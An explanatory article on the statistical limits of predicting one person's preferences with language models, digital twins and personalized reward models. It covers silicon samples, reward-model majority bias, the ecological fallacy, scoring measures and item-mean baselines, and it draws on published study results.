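# Limits on predicting an individual user's preferences in personalized AI alignment

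## What is predicted when an AI system models a person?

Personalized AI alignment is the attempt to make an AI system act on what its individual user wants, rather than on what people in general want. Users do not spell out every preference, so developers need some way to use what they have on a user, such as a few demographic facts, past conversations or earlier choices, to predict what that user would say or choose next. From a short description of a person, a language model can often estimate how people of that description answer a survey question, but its estimate of that one person's own answer is usually much poorer. Both findings can be true because the first is about a group and the second is about one member of it.

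### Language models, personas and digital twins

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word, given the text so far. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gives an example: after "Can you come", "home" is likely and "bananas" is not, but changing "come" to "eat" reverses this. To produce longer text, the program draws a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The opening text therefore affects everything generated after it, which is why a researcher can get answers in the manner of a particular kind of person by putting a description of that person first.

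A persona is a description of a person, and it can be more or less detailed. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) worked with a panel of Dutch households. Their least detailed persona contained 34 background variables, such as age, household composition and income bracket. The most detailed one also included a written summary of the person's earlier survey answers and the past answers closest to the question being asked.

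Many different people fit the same persona, so a model can predict the persona's typical answer without predicting what a particular person would say. Suchecki and Florès (2026) measured this difference in *Answering the persona, not the person*. They built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each from a profile of one European Social Survey participant's recorded attributes, and compared each respondent's answers to 15 attitude questions with the participant's own. Answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash correlated 0.59 with the estimated typical answer for the profile, but only 0.28 with the participant's answers. The real participants' answers correlated 0.44 with the typical answer for their own profile, so the model matched the profile more closely than they did.

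A survey simulation repeats the exercise over many personas and tallies the results. Researchers call the simulated participants synthetic respondents, and a set of them a silicon sample. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a report by a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), describes uses that range from checking a questionnaire for broken logic, through filling in missing answers, to replacing human respondents altogether. The task force considers replacing respondents particularly risky. Under AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), AI-generated responses do not count as research participants, and researchers should not call such data a poll or a survey.

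A digital twin uses answers that one particular person has given to respond to further questions as that person would (*Synthetic Personalities*, 2026). *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025), the main public dataset for building twins, covers 2,058 people in the United States who answered 500 questions on their demographics, personality, cognitive abilities and economic preferences. They spent an average of 2.42 hours answering over four waves. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) turned these records into twins simply by placing each person's answers, about 128,000 characters of text, in front of the new question. *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations* (2026) presents a platform that can run both twins and synthetic respondents. It distinguishes twins, which each mimic a specific individual, from synthetic respondents, which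 represent only a segment of the population. The distinction matters for testing because only a twin can be checked against the answers of the real person it mimics.

### Reward models

Besides surveys, AI systems model people in the training of assistants. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard procedure. Developers first train a language model on examples of questions with good answers, so that it replies to a request instead of continuing the text. They then show people pairs of replies to the same request and record which one each person prefers. They use these choices to train a separate reward model, which takes a request and a reply and returns a single number for how good the reply is. Finally, the assistant generates many replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring replies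 more likely. This procedure is now one part of a longer training process that includes other methods, such as training on problems whose answers a program can check.

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out in statistical terms. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two replies, then

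P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a larger difference moves the probability closer to 0 or 1. The formula has no variable for the person choosing. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Suppose that 70 percent of users prefer a formal reply to a certain request and 30 percent prefer a casual one. The best-fitting reward model scores the formal reply higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Reinforcement learning then amplifies this difference. Developers normally add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, because the assistant could otherwise exploit errors in the reward model. If the starting model gave the two replies equally often and the penalty has a weight of 0.1, the optimal assistant gives e^(0.85/0.1), or nearly 5,000, formal replies for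 every casual one. The 30 percent of users who prefer a casual reply therefore almost always get a formal one. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes two users with opposite tastes, where the shared score is about equal for both replies and so satisfies neither user.

Pooling everyone's choices produces a model of the average rater. *PEBS* (2026) points out that this average does not correspond to any individual rater, and *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the same effect as a systematic bias toward the majority. The proposed remedy is a personalized reward model, which also takes information about the user as input, so it can score the same reply differently for different people.

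### One task and three targets

A twin and a personalized reward model both use information about one person to predict that person's answer to an item the system has not seen them answer. An item can be a survey question or a choice between two replies. In a survey, people report what they think or would do, while in preference data they pick between two texts in front of them. The evidence from each kind of item needs separate treatment because the two may not be equally predictable.

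Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, split any answer into two parts:

answer = item mean + deviation.

An AI system that models a person can try to predict three things about the answers to an item. The first is the item mean, which is the average human answer. The second is the distribution of answers, meaning how widely they spread and how common each one is, and success at predicting it is called distributional fidelity. The third is each person's deviation, meaning how far their answer lies above or below the item mean, and success at predicting it is called individual fidelity.

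Take four invented people who rate three statements about an assistant from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The deviations are in parentheses.

| Person | "Keep replies short" | "Make jokes" | "Correct me unasked" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 (+2) | 1 (−1) | 6 (+2) |
| Ben | 6 (+1) | 3 (+1) | 2 (−2) |
| Chloe | 4 (−1) | 1 (−1) | 5 (+1) |
| Dev | 3 (−2) | 3 (+1) | 3 (−1) |
| Item mean | 5 | 2 | 4 |

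A model could predict all twelve answers perfectly, but a clerk could then accidentally swap Ana's file with Dev's and Ben's with Chloe's before anyone uses the predictions.

| Person | "Keep replies short" | "Make jokes" | "Correct me unasked" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 (−2) | 3 (+1) | 3 (−1) |
| Ben | 4 (−1) | 1 (−1) | 5 (+1) |
| Chloe | 6 (+1) | 3 (+1) | 2 (−2) |
| Dev | 7 (+2) | 1 (−1) | 6 (+2) |
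| Mean prediction | 5 | 2 | 4 |

The bottom row has not changed, so the item means are still correct. Each column holds the same four numbers, so the distributions are also correct. The relations between columns are unchanged too, because whole rows moved together. In both tables, the people who want fewer jokes want more correction. But all twelve predicted deviations now have the wrong sign. This swap pairs people with opposite preferences to make the errors easy to see. A random shuffle among many people would leave predicted and actual deviations roughly unrelated.

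Ahn and colleagues applied the shuffle to real predictions from digital twins of 1,728 people. With each prediction matched to the right person, the squared correlation between predicted and actual deviations was 4.44 percent. They then reassigned the predictions among the participants 10,000 times, and the squared correlation never exceeded 0.036 percent. The predictions therefore contained some information about the particular people they were made for, but not much.

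The same arithmetic applies to a choice between two replies. Suppose choosing the formal reply counts as 1 and choosing the casual reply counts as 0. If 70 percent of people choose the formal reply, the item mean is 0.7, and someone who chose the casual one has a deviation of −0.7. Because there are only two possible answers, the mean determines the whole distribution, so the first two targets become the same. The only thing left to predict is which people are in the 30 percent who chose the casual reply.

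### Where the survey work came from

The term "silicon sample" comes from a 2023 paper by Argyle and colleagues in *Political Analysis*. They used OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 and data from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters. For each survey participant, they turned details such as race, gender, age, ideology and party into a short first-person backstory, then had the model complete a sentence about how that person had voted.

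Part of the idea was a statistical correction. The people whose writing fills the internet are not a representative sample of voters, so a model's unprompted output will not match the electorate. But if the model has the right vote probabilities for each kind of person, a researcher can take the mix of people from a proper survey and only the conditional probabilities from the model:

P(vote) = Σ P(vote | backstory) × P(backstory in the survey).

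The model's totals were fairly close to the survey's. It predicted 39.1 percent support for Mitt Romney in 2012, compared with 40.4 percent among the survey's participants. For Donald Trump, it predicted 43.2 percent in 2016, compared with 47.7 percent in the survey, and 47.2 percent in 2020, compared with 41.2 percent.

Argyle and colleagues wrote that their claim did not imply that the model could simulate a specific person. In their most demanding test, on the associations among a dozen survey answers, they did not check the match person by person. They did report individual agreement for votes. The model's vote matched the participant's in 85 to 89 percent of cases, depending on the year, but the backstories included party and ideology, which are strong clues to how someone votes. Agreement was 97 percent among strong partisans. Among pure independents, it was 59, 62 and 53 percent in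 the three elections, where random guessing would get about 50 percent.

A second early line of work measured the models' own leanings. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls to nine models and compared the distribution of each model's answers with those of the US public and 60 demographic groups. On most topics, the models' answers differed from the public's about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' answers on climate change differ from each other. Instructing a model to answer as a member of a given group brought its answers only modestly closer to that group's. The comparison used individual respondents' answers only as part of a group's distribution.

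These models are long out of date, and the early results now matter mostly as the origin of the method. Later work has made its aggregate success look less secure. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) revisited the test of associations, varying choices such as the model and the prompt format, and found that the correlation between the human and simulated patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. Newer models have not removed the problem. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that samples made with GPT-5.4 still diverge meaningfully from the human ones. Even the first two targets are therefore hard to predict accurately.

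### Why an assistant needs the third target

How much the shuffle matters depends on who uses the predictions. A pollster who publishes only the average support for short replies could use the second table without noticing the shuffle, because the model's figure for Ana is 4 points too low, its figure for Dev is 4 points too high, and the errors cancel. If the pollster also reports results by age or party, each prediction has to stay in the right group, but it can still be assigned to the wrong person within that group. Rothschild and colleagues similarly write that distributional fidelity may matter most for published totals and cross-tabulations, while anyone who releases individual-level data has to show accuracy for each respondent.

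An assistant serves its users one at a time, so its error with one user doesn't cancel its error with another. Working from the second table, it would give Ana longer replies with more jokes and hold back the corrections she asked for, while Dev would get curt messages full of corrections. It would serve both badly, even though its average behavior across users matched what they want on average. These people would do better with no personalization, because an assistant that treated everyone according to the item means (5, 2 and 4) would miss their wishes by 1.3 points on average, compared with 2.7 for the shuffled predictions.

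Predicting the individual accurately matters more when a system acts in someone's place. Peng and colleagues list negotiating, working and dating on a person's behalf among the uses that developers have in mind for digital twins. In a negotiation, the other side will hold Ana to whatever her twin agrees to, and an accurate model of what people like Ana usually accept protects her only to the extent that she resembles them.

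## How can a model match a group and still miss its members?

The more a group's members differ from one another, the less accurately the group's average predicts a member's answer. If they disagree almost as much as the whole population does, the average is a poor guide to any of them. Statisticians measure disagreement by the variance, the average squared distance between the answers and their mean. They can split the whole population's variance into a part between groups and a part within them.

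### Variance between and within groups

Let *Y* be a person's answer to one item and *G* the group that the person belongs to. Writing E for an average, the law of total variance is

Var(*Y*) = Var(E[*Y* | *G*]) + E[Var(*Y* | *G*)].

The term Var(E[*Y* | *G*]) is the between-group variance, which measures how far the groups' averages lie from the overall average. The term E[Var(*Y* | *G*)] is the within-group variance, which measures how far people lie from their own group's average. A predictor that uses only group membership cannot distinguish members of the same group, so the best it can do is predict each group's average. All of the within-group variance remains as error, and the largest share of the variance the predictor can explain is therefore the between-group variance divided by the total variance.

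Suppose a population consists of two groups of equal size, and 60 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B say yes to a question. Counting yes as 1 and no as 0, the overall average is 0.5 and the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each group's average is 0.1 from the overall average, so the variance between groups is 0.1² = 0.01. The remaining 0.24 is the variance within each group, 0.6 × 0.4. Group membership therefore explains 0.01/0.25, or 4 percent, of the variance in answers, and the correlation between group and answer is the square root of that share, or 0.2. The other 96 percent of the variance is within the groups, even though a pollster would call a gap of 20 percentage points a real division of opinion.

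This limit depends on how people are described rather than on the people themselves, because a "group" can be everyone who fits the same persona, however detailed. Suppose a second trait divides each group in half, so that the yes shares are 80 and 40 percent in the two halves of group A, and 60 and 20 percent in the two halves of group B. Groups A and B still average 60 and 40 percent. The four averages now lie 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 from the overall average, so the variance between them is 0.05, and the two traits together explain 20 percent of the total variance. A second trait unrelated to the question would not have increased the variance explained.

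### Predicting a person and reproducing a distribution

Now suppose a model has the original shares of 60 and 40 percent exactly right and must predict each person's answer. If it predicts the majority answer for each group, yes in group A and no in group B, it is correct for 60 percent of people. It could instead draw each person's answer at random, using the group's probabilities. In group A, the draw and the person's answer are both yes with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and both no with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the draw is right 52 percent of the time. The same is true in group B.

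| | Majority answer | Random draw | Actual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes in group A | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Yes in group B | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| Individuals predicted correctly | 60% | 52% | |
| Correlation with actual answers | 0.20 | 0.04 | |

The random draws reproduce both groups' distributions but predict individuals' answers little better than a coin toss. The majority answers are the best possible predictions for individuals given this information, but they turn a 20-point gap between the groups into a 100-point gap and remove all disagreement within each group. More information about the groups would not help, because the model's information about them is already perfect and the two tasks require different outputs. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), which describes simulations of 1,052 Americans,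 makes the related point that a simulation can predict each person's answers well and still understate how much people vary.

One possible remedy is to ask the model for probabilities instead of answers. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) compared eight ways of getting multiple-choice answers from ten open-weight models, using four political surveys. When a method produced probabilities, they used the most probable option to score predictions for individuals and the average probabilities across people to score predictions for subgroups. Restricting the model to a single choice improved individual predictions on all four surveys, compared with the common practice of reading the probabilities of the first word in its reply. For subgroups, having the model write out a probability for every option worked better on three of the four surveys.

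Ahnert and colleagues also looked for the 2016 voters who were hardest to predict from their recorded attributes. One was a strong Democrat in California who reported voting for Trump, and another was an extremely conservative, strong Republican in Texas who reported voting for Clinton. A statistical model gave each of these votes a probability of about zero. Such people can exist even when the description of their group is accurate. If 3 percent of strong Democrats vote for a Republican, a model that describes strong Democrats perfectly will still predict the wrong vote for that 3 percent.

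### Robinson's correlations between averages

Researchers were mistaking group patterns for individual ones long before language models existed. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950) uses the 1930 US census to illustrate this mistake. About 16 percent of Black residents aged ten and over were illiterate, compared with about 3 percent of white residents. Across individuals, the correlation between race and illiteracy was 0.203, so race explained about 4 percent of the variance, as group membership does in the example above. But the correlation between the percentage of Black residents and the percentage of illiterate residents was 0.773 across the 48 states and 0.946 across the country's nine geographic divisions.

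A correlation between group averages can have the opposite sign from the correlation between individuals. Immigrants were more often illiterate than people born in the United States, and the individual correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was 0.118. Across the nine census divisions, the correlation was −0.619 because divisions with more immigrants had less illiteracy overall. A division's percentages show how many residents are foreign-born and how many are illiterate, but not how many are both.

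Robinson's formula connects the two kinds of correlation. Rearranged, it is

*r* = η<sub>X</sub> η<sub>Y</sub> *r*<sub>e</sub> + √(1 − η<sub>X</sub>²) √(1 − η<sub>Y</sub>²) *r*<sub>w</sub>.

Here *r* is the correlation across all individuals, *r*<sub>e</sub> is the correlation between group averages, and *r*<sub>w</sub> is the average correlation within groups. η<sub>X</sub>² and η<sub>Y</sub>² are the shares of the variance in X and Y that lie between groups.

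The formula also applies when *X* is a model's prediction and *Y* is the person's answer. In the 60/40 example, the random draws have the same group averages as the actual answers, so *r*<sub>e</sub> is 1. Within each group, the draws are unrelated to people's answers, so *r*<sub>w</sub> is 0. Only 4 percent of the variance lies between groups, which makes both η terms 0.2. The individual correlation is therefore 0.2 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.04, even though the group averages correlate perfectly.

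Earlier researchers had noticed that the correlation tends to rise as the areas get larger, and Robinson explained why. Merging small areas changes both the η terms and the correlations inside the areas, but the fall in the η terms usually has the larger effect. Comparing simulated and human averages, by question or by demographic group, likewise leaves out most of the individual variation. In 1958, Selvin coined the term "ecological fallacy" for the mistake of reading such results as facts about individuals. *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics* (2011) quotes Lawrence Hubert and Howard Wainer, who point out that Thorndike had already written about the mistake in 1939.

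### Four ways to score predictions

Scores for individual predictions can be misleading even when a researcher can compare the predictions with each person's real answers. Suppose three users rate four statements about an assistant from 1 to 7, and two systems predict the ratings. The averaging system predicts each statement's mean rating for every user. The sorting system ranks the users correctly on every statement, but each of its predictions is one point off. The table gives the actual ratings, with the sorting system's predictions in parentheses.

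| | "Explain your reasoning" | "Give examples" | "Use headings" | "Use emojis" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 7 (6) | 4 (3) | 3 (4) | 3 (4) |
| Finn | 6 (5) | 6 (5) | 2 (3) | 1 (2) |
| Gus | 5 (4) | 5 (4) | 4 (5) | 2 (3) |
| Item mean | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The averaging system cannot tell the users apart at all, but it wins on two of four common measures.

| Measure | Averaging system | Sorting system |
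|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Correlation across questions, average of the three users | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Per-item correlation | 0 | 1 |
| De-meaned R² | 0 | 0.40 |

The correlation between a constant prediction and anything else is undefined, because the prediction does not vary. The zeros follow Peng and colleagues, who count such cases as 0.

**Accuracy** is one minus the mean absolute error divided by the range of the scale. The averaging system is off by 0.67 points on average and the scale has a range of 6, so its accuracy is 1 − 0.67/6 = 0.89. Accuracy is high whenever people's answers lie fairly close to the item mean, whether or not the system has used any information about them. Even random answers reached 0.629 in the studies by Peng and colleagues. Two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1 differ by a third on average, which would give an accuracy of 0.67.

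When the options have no order, researchers usually report the share of exact matches, which has the same weakness. On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes, Park and colleagues found that predicting the most common answer for everyone was right 59.3 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for random guessing. Likewise, if 70 percent of people choose the more formal of two replies, a reward model that always favors the formal one is right 70 percent of the time without using any information about the user.

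An average error also doesn't show which people a model predicts badly. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had models read Facebook users' posts and then answer a personality questionnaire as those users. They reported the errors separately for people with low, intermediate and high scores on each trait. The models did better for people near the middle. For people at the extremes, they often predicted values near the middle, or did well at one end and badly at the other. A good average can therefore hide failures for people with unusual preferences, who have the most to gain from personalization.

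**Correlation across questions** compares one person's predicted and actual answers over all the items. It can be high simply because the items have different average answers. Most users in the example want an assistant to explain its reasoning and few want emojis, so the predictions of a system that has learned only this will correlate well with nearly everyone's answers. Ahn and colleagues checked the effect on 1,567 people and their digital twins. The twins' predictions had an average correlation of 0.350 with the person's own answers, compared with 0.415 for the average answers of everyone else.

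According to Peng and colleagues, the correlations that Park's team reported were of this kind. That would help explain one of the team's results. Simulations given only demographic facts predicted people's scores on five personality traits with a correlation of 0.73, but their mean absolute error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as predicting the sample mean for everyone.

**Per-item correlation** takes one item at a time and compares predicted and actual answers across people. Predicting the item mean for everyone cannot raise it, so a system has to tell people apart to score well. But it ignores the level of the predictions, so the sorting system gets a perfect 1 although it is wrong about every rating. Peng and colleagues found a real example among their 164 outcomes, a rating of how far people felt a lack of control. Giving the twins full personas instead of demographic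 ones made them much better at ordering people, raising the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

Whether that is a serious fault depends on what else is available. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) explains that a constant bias is easy to repair, because a researcher can estimate the average error from a modest number of human answers and subtract it. No such correction can supply information about individuals that the predictions lack. In this respect the sorting system is the more useful of the two, because asking a few people would show that it is one point too low on some statements and one point too high on others.

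Per-item correlation can also reflect differences unrelated to personality or preference. Participants in an experiment may see different versions of a question, and a model can raise its correlation by predicting which version will get higher answers. Peng and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.080 for a model that had no information about the participants, and they attribute it to such variations. The fair test for an experiment is therefore whether a twin predicts who answers above or below the average for their own version.

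**De-meaned R²** is the squared correlation between answers and predictions, pooled across all people and items, after subtracting each item's average human answer from both. Like per-item correlation, it doesn't reward a system for predicting which statements are popular, but it does fall when predictions are too high on some items and too low on others. That is why the sorting system scores only 0.40. It would score 1 if each system's predictions were centered on their own item averages instead. The choice matters less in real data, where Ahn and colleagues found 4.44 percent using the human averages and 5.70 percent using the model's own.

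The de-meaned R² misses two kinds of error. It gives a perfect score to a system that predicts every deviation at a tenth of its true size. It also hides whether the correlation was positive or negative, because squaring removes the sign. In the earlier example of the swapped files, every predicted deviation has the wrong sign, yet the de-meaned R² is 0.84. Anyone who uses the measure has to check that the correlation is positive before squaring it.

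### The item-mean baseline

The averaging system is a simple form of the item-mean baseline. The mean must exclude the person's own answer, because otherwise the baseline would use the answer it is supposed to predict. Ahn and colleagues therefore divided participants into five batches and predicted the answers in each batch from the averages of the other four. Because the baseline uses nothing about the person, its score on any measure is what a system can achieve without personalization. Only the amount by which a system exceeds that score can be evidence of personalization.

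Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that favored using language models to simulate people. By their criteria, 35 tested only averages, 11 also tested distributions, and only 6 compared predictions with each person's answers over several questions. None of those 6 reported an item-mean baseline, which predicts that everyone will give the average answer to each question.

One objection is that the majority-answer baseline has an unfair advantage, since it needs other people's answers to the same question. A company that wants to simulate reactions to a new product doesn't have those answers. Jia and colleagues left such baselines out of their comparison for this reason. The objection is sound if the issue is whether a model is worth using before anyone has answered the question. But it doesn't support a claim that the model has captured a particular person, because a prediction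 that ignores the person would have scored as well. Researchers can also avoid the problem by running the same model without the persona, as Peng and colleagues and Di Cursi and colleagues did, and measuring how much the personal information adds.

Losing to the baseline does not prove that a system knows nothing about individuals, either. Suppose a system has the item means right, its predicted deviations have a correlation of *r* with the actual ones, and they spread *s* times as widely as the actual ones. Its mean squared error, as a multiple of the baseline's, is

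1 + *s*² − 2*rs*.

This is below 1 only if *s* is less than 2*r*. With a correlation of 0.2, the system beats the baseline only if its predictions spread less than 40 percent as widely as human answers. If they spread equally widely, as distributional fidelity requires, the squared error is 1.6 times the baseline's. This is the same conflict as the one between majority answers and random draws, but on a continuous scale. A system with some information about individuals can have a larger error than the item mean because its predictions vary too widely. Baseline comparisons should therefore include a per-item correlation or a de-meaned R², which can detect that information even when the error is no smaller than the baseline's.

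### Opposite verdicts on the same twins

These differences between measures explain an apparent contradiction in the research on digital twins. Toubia's team, which built the Twin-2K-500 dataset, reported that its twins predicted people's held-out answers with about 72 percent accuracy. People's own earlier answers to the same questions predicted their later ones with about 82 percent accuracy, so the twins seemed to achieve 88 percent of the best accuracy one could expect. Peng and colleagues then tested twins of the same people on new studies and found an average per-item correlation of only 0.20 between the twins' answers and the people's.

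The verdict changed because the measure changed. The new studies also asked different questions, but the twins' accuracy was 0.748, no worse than before, so harder questions don't explain the change. Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the original test's scoring and calculated that the twins reached 89.0 percent of the accuracy with which people repeated their own answers, while the item-mean baseline reached 92.6 percent.

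## How well do language models predict one person's survey answers?

Results differ widely between studies. In the most successful one, a model given a person's interview and survey answers predicted that person's responses far better than guessing the most common answer would. In the broadest test of digital twins, the model did slightly worse than predicting the average answer to each question. Much of the difference seems to depend on how relevant the information about a person is to the question.

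### Simulations built from interviews

Park and colleagues built an AI voice interviewer that interviewed each of their 1,052 participants for about two hours. It followed an existing research script that moves from the person's life story to their views on social issues, and it generated its own follow-up questions. The transcripts average 6,491 words. The participants then answered the General Social Survey and a 44-item personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

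People don't always give the same answer twice, so the repetition provides a benchmark. On the General Social Survey, participants agreed with their own earlier answers 79.5 percent of the time. In the first version of the paper, from 2024, simulations of these people were 85 percent as accurate as the people themselves. The current version has a new title and uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows how often the predictions matched the participants' answers, and gives that rate as a share of the 79.5 percent benchmark.

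| Information about the person | Exact matches | Share of benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| None (most common answer for everyone) | 59.3% | 75% |
| Short self-description | 59.7% | 75% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |

Every method looks good in the last column because the most common answer alone reaches 75 percent of the benchmark, so improvement over that answer is more informative. The most common answer scores 20.2 points below the participants' own consistency. Using the interview and survey answers together closed 13.5 of those points, or about two-thirds, while using demographic facts closed 1.1.

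Another test supports the conclusion that the richer simulations captured differences between people. For 200 participants, the team also ran the model with no information about the person. Simulations based on demographic facts matched these generic answers 75 percent of the time and the participant's own answers 61 percent of the time. For simulations based on interviews and survey answers, the figures were 64 and 73 percent, respectively.

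The model could have scored well by finding the answers in its input, so the team removed the target questions from the survey answers it received. The team also screened all 54,694 pairs of survey and interview questions and dropped 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview. Some answers still came up during the two-hour interviews. The team estimates that the interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For example, a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Such inferences are useful, but they test a model's ability to draw conclusions from a biography rather than its ability to predict opinions the person hasn't expressed.

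The improvement did not extend to the economic games, in which participants decided how much money to share, contribute or entrust to someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations from interviews and survey answers were off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.27 for simulations from demographic facts and 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. Participants' own choices differed by only 0.21 between the two occasions, so a better predictor was possible. The simulated choices were too close to the ones that earn the most money, and more information about the person did not correct this.

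Three of the authors cofounded Simile, a company that develops AI simulations of people, and a fourth holds equity in it. They designed the study and collected the data before they founded the company, but revised the paper afterward. Other academics can request access to the survey answers and the simulated answers. The interviews remain private, which limits how far outsiders can check the best results.

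### Digital twins on classic experiments

The 88 percent figure for digital twins is also accuracy relative to people's own consistency, but on different kinds of questions. In *Database Report*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) held back 88 questions that participants had answered twice. Of these, 48 came from 16 well-known experiments on judgment and decision-making, and 40 asked whether the person would buy a product at a certain price. Given each person's other answers, GPT-4.1-mini predicted the missing ones with 71.72 percent accuracy, compared with 59.17 percent for random answers. With other models, input formats and instructions, accuracy stayed between 67.88 and 71.92 percent.

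On some questions, nearly all the twins gave the same answer. One experiment asked people to estimate how many African countries belong to the United Nations. About 10 percent of people gave the correct number, 54, compared with 98.8 percent of the twins. Another described a flu that kills 10 percent of those who catch it and a vaccine that prevents it but kills 5 percent of those who take it. About 45 percent of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4 percent of the twins. The twins' answers are arguably more sensible, but they are so uniform that they cannot show which people would refuse the vaccine.

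This also affects results for the whole sample. People in the study reproduced 10 of the 11 classic effects measured by comparing groups who saw different versions of a question. The twins reproduced only 5 of those 10. In one experiment, people thought better of a surgeon's decision to operate when the operation succeeded than when it failed. The twins approved of the decision in both cases.

### Nineteen new studies of the same people

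Classic experiments have another weakness as a test, because a model may have learned their results during training. Peng and colleagues (*Science Advances*, 2026) therefore invited the people the twins were modeled on to take part in 19 new studies. In all, 1,784 people took part. Researchers from several fields contributed the studies, on topics including privacy, political news, luxury goods and hiring by algorithm. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how likely a person was to apply for a certain job or share a certain article. The team registered these outcomes and its main performance measures in advance, so it could not choose favorable ones afterward.

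To measure what the personal information contributed, the team compared twins given a person's full record of more than 500 answers with twins given less information.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average per-item correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no language model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

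Most of the model's accuracy does not depend on information about the person. Without any personal information, the model was 0.105 more accurate than random answers, and the full record added only 0.014. The difference in accuracy between the full record and the 14 demographic facts is small enough to be due to chance.

The full record affected the per-item correlation more, which was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes and statistically significant for 97. The twins therefore contain some information about individuals, but a correlation of 0.197 is weak. If predictions and answers both followed a bell curve, twins with this correlation would put two randomly chosen people in the right order about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

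*Synthetic Personalities* reports that the twins' answers also varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Ahn and colleagues calculated that, for a typical outcome, the standard deviation of the twins' answers, a measure of their spread, was 63 percent of the standard deviation of people's answers.

The twins' answers vary too little to match the human distribution, but a wider spread would not make them better at predicting individuals. With a correlation of 0.197, predictions have a lower squared error than the item mean only if their spread is below 2*r*, or 39 percent of the human spread. The twins' spread is 63 percent, so their squared error is about 15 percent larger than the item mean's, even if the model gets every item mean right.

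### Comparison with the item-mean baseline

Ahn and colleagues compared the predictions from this and three other projects with the item-mean baseline. Besides the two twin datasets, they used Argyle and colleagues' GPT-3 predictions of four political attitudes, and SocSci210, a collection of 210 social science experiments. For SocSci210, they tested a model on 40 of the experiments after its developers had trained it on participants' answers from the other 170.

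| Dataset and model | Language model's accuracy | Baseline's accuracy | De-meaned R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia study (the 19 new studies), GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| US election survey, GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

Accuracy is calculated differently from row to row, so only the two scores within a row are comparable. The baseline scored 1.1 to 2.9 points higher than the language models on all four datasets. The language models distinguished between people to some extent, as the last column shows, but not well enough to make up for their other errors.

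All four models are now old, but age alone does not explain the result. In the Columbia study, newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro distinguished people less well than GPT-4.1 did. Simulations can also beat the baseline, as the best ones by Park and colleagues outperformed the most common answer by 13.5 points.

The main objection to the baseline, that it needs other people's answers to the same question, loses much of its force because a few answers are enough. Suppose that *n* people have answered a question and that the variance of answers is σ². The average of *n* answers differs from the true item mean by a squared error of σ²/*n*, on average. If the researcher uses it to predict another person's answer, the expected squared error is

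σ²(1 + 1/*n*).

Predicting with the average of ten people's answers gives a squared error only 10 percent larger than predicting with the exact item mean. In the Columbia study, the language model missed by an average of 24.2 points on a 100-point scale, 4.8 percent more than the baseline's 23.1. If the errors follow a bell curve, an average of about ten people's answers would do as well as the model. Peng and colleagues reached a similar figure another way, estimating that the twins' average answer is about as close to the human average as the average of ten real people would be. So on these questions, the objection matters only when a researcher can't ask even ten people.

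If an earlier survey asked the same question, its most common answer can be used to predict how people in a new sample will respond, without using any answers from that sample. Park and colleagues predicted their participants' answers this way, using the public 2022 General Social Survey, and were right 56.3 percent of the time on the 132 questions that the surveys shared.

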